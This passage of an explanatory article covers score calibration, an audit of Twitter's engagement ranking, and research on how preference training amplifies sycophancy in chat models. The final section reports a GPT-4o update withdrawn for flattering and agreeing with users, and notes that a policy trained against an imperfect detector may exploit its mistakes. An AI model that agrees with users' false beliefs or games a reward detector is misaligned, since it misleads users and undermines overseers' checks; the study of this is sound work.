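| The same, with Fan and colleagues' correction | 0.462 |
| Isotonic regression by rank group | 0.026 |

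Calibrating on all items more than doubled the error where it mattered. Fan and colleagues' method, which shrinks predictions to counter overestimates, increased the error even more, and Sato found that this method increased it in almost every test. The method assumes that the model is right on average before selection, but many of the top items here were already underrated. Calibrating by rank group worked better because it estimates the direction of the error from the data. None of these methods changes which items the system recommends.

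### Predicting engagement well

The corrections so far make scores match a chosen outcome, but in social feeds that outcome may not be the right one. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited this ranking in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

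The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both +0.24), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted, but for political tweets the algorithm did worse than showing the newest ones.

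Better predictions of engagement wouldn't necessarily have fixed this, because a model can predict clicks or replies accurately even when they are the wrong thing to optimize. Suppose 8% of readers reply to an angry tweet and 4% to a calm one, but 40% want to see more tweets like the angry one and 60% want more like the calm one. A model that predicts both reply rates exactly is perfectly calibrated, but ranking by its predictions puts the angry tweet first, even though fewer readers want more like it.

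The audit recorded which tweets the algorithm selected and how users rated them, but not the algorithm's predictions. Blaming the target rather than errors in predicting it is therefore an inference. It is plausible because the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform in Twitter's own experiments.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's stated preferences. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, and the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Users' stated preferences may therefore also be an incomplete measure of a good feed.

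This part of the study was exploratory, and half of the available tweets had already been selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit covered a single period, so it doesn't show whether the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes. The researchers cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' hostility to the other party.

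### Agreement in chat models

Chat models trained on people's preferences can have the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. The sycophancy and the withdrawal were observed, but the cause is OpenAI's own diagnosis. Shapira and colleagues note that accounts like this leave it unclear when the bias comes from the reward and when optimization amplifies it.

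Their analysis treats the two separately, starting with optimization. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing answers and M₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. At the KL-regularized optimum:

new share of agreeing answers = p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

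Agreement with the false belief increases whenever M₁ is larger than M₀, unless the policy already agrees always or never. Under weak optimization, M₁ is larger nearly always because agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

For example, suppose half of the starting answers agree with the user and half correct the user. All the correcting answers score 0.5, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Correcting answers have the higher average score, 0.5 to 0.2, and at β = 2 the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, to 48%. But that share rises to 70% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.25. A developer who tested only weak optimization, such as β = 2, would wrongly conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

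The other part of the analysis traces the reward's bias to the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the annotators' average log-odds of choosing them are positive. This average can be negative even when annotators choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time on nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time on the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

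A reward model that predicted annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce their biases. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. They suggest that annotators may favor answers that seem supportive or that match a misconception they share with the user.

To see how common biased rewards are, researchers added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as a wrong answer the user tentatively suggests. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The reward models scored correction higher on average for most prompts, but optimizing against them would still increase agreement on many others.

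The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to a different model's answers. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward models had favored it and fell on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than before training. These results support the account that optimization amplifies a biased reward. The claim that the bias comes from annotators rests mainly on the theorem, because the experiments measured reward models and not the people whose choices trained them. The theorem also assumes unlimited preference data, and the formula for the optimized policy assumes exact optimization.

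Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a prompt is

β × log(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₀ is larger

In the example above, the penalty is 0.43 at β = 0.5, and it lowers the share of agreeing answers from 70% back to 50%. The resulting policy is closer to the ordinary optimum in KL divergence than any other policy that doesn't increase agreement. The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. Doing so requires detecting agreement reliably during training, which is hard because a model can endorse a belief without stating it, for instance through selective framing. They warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.
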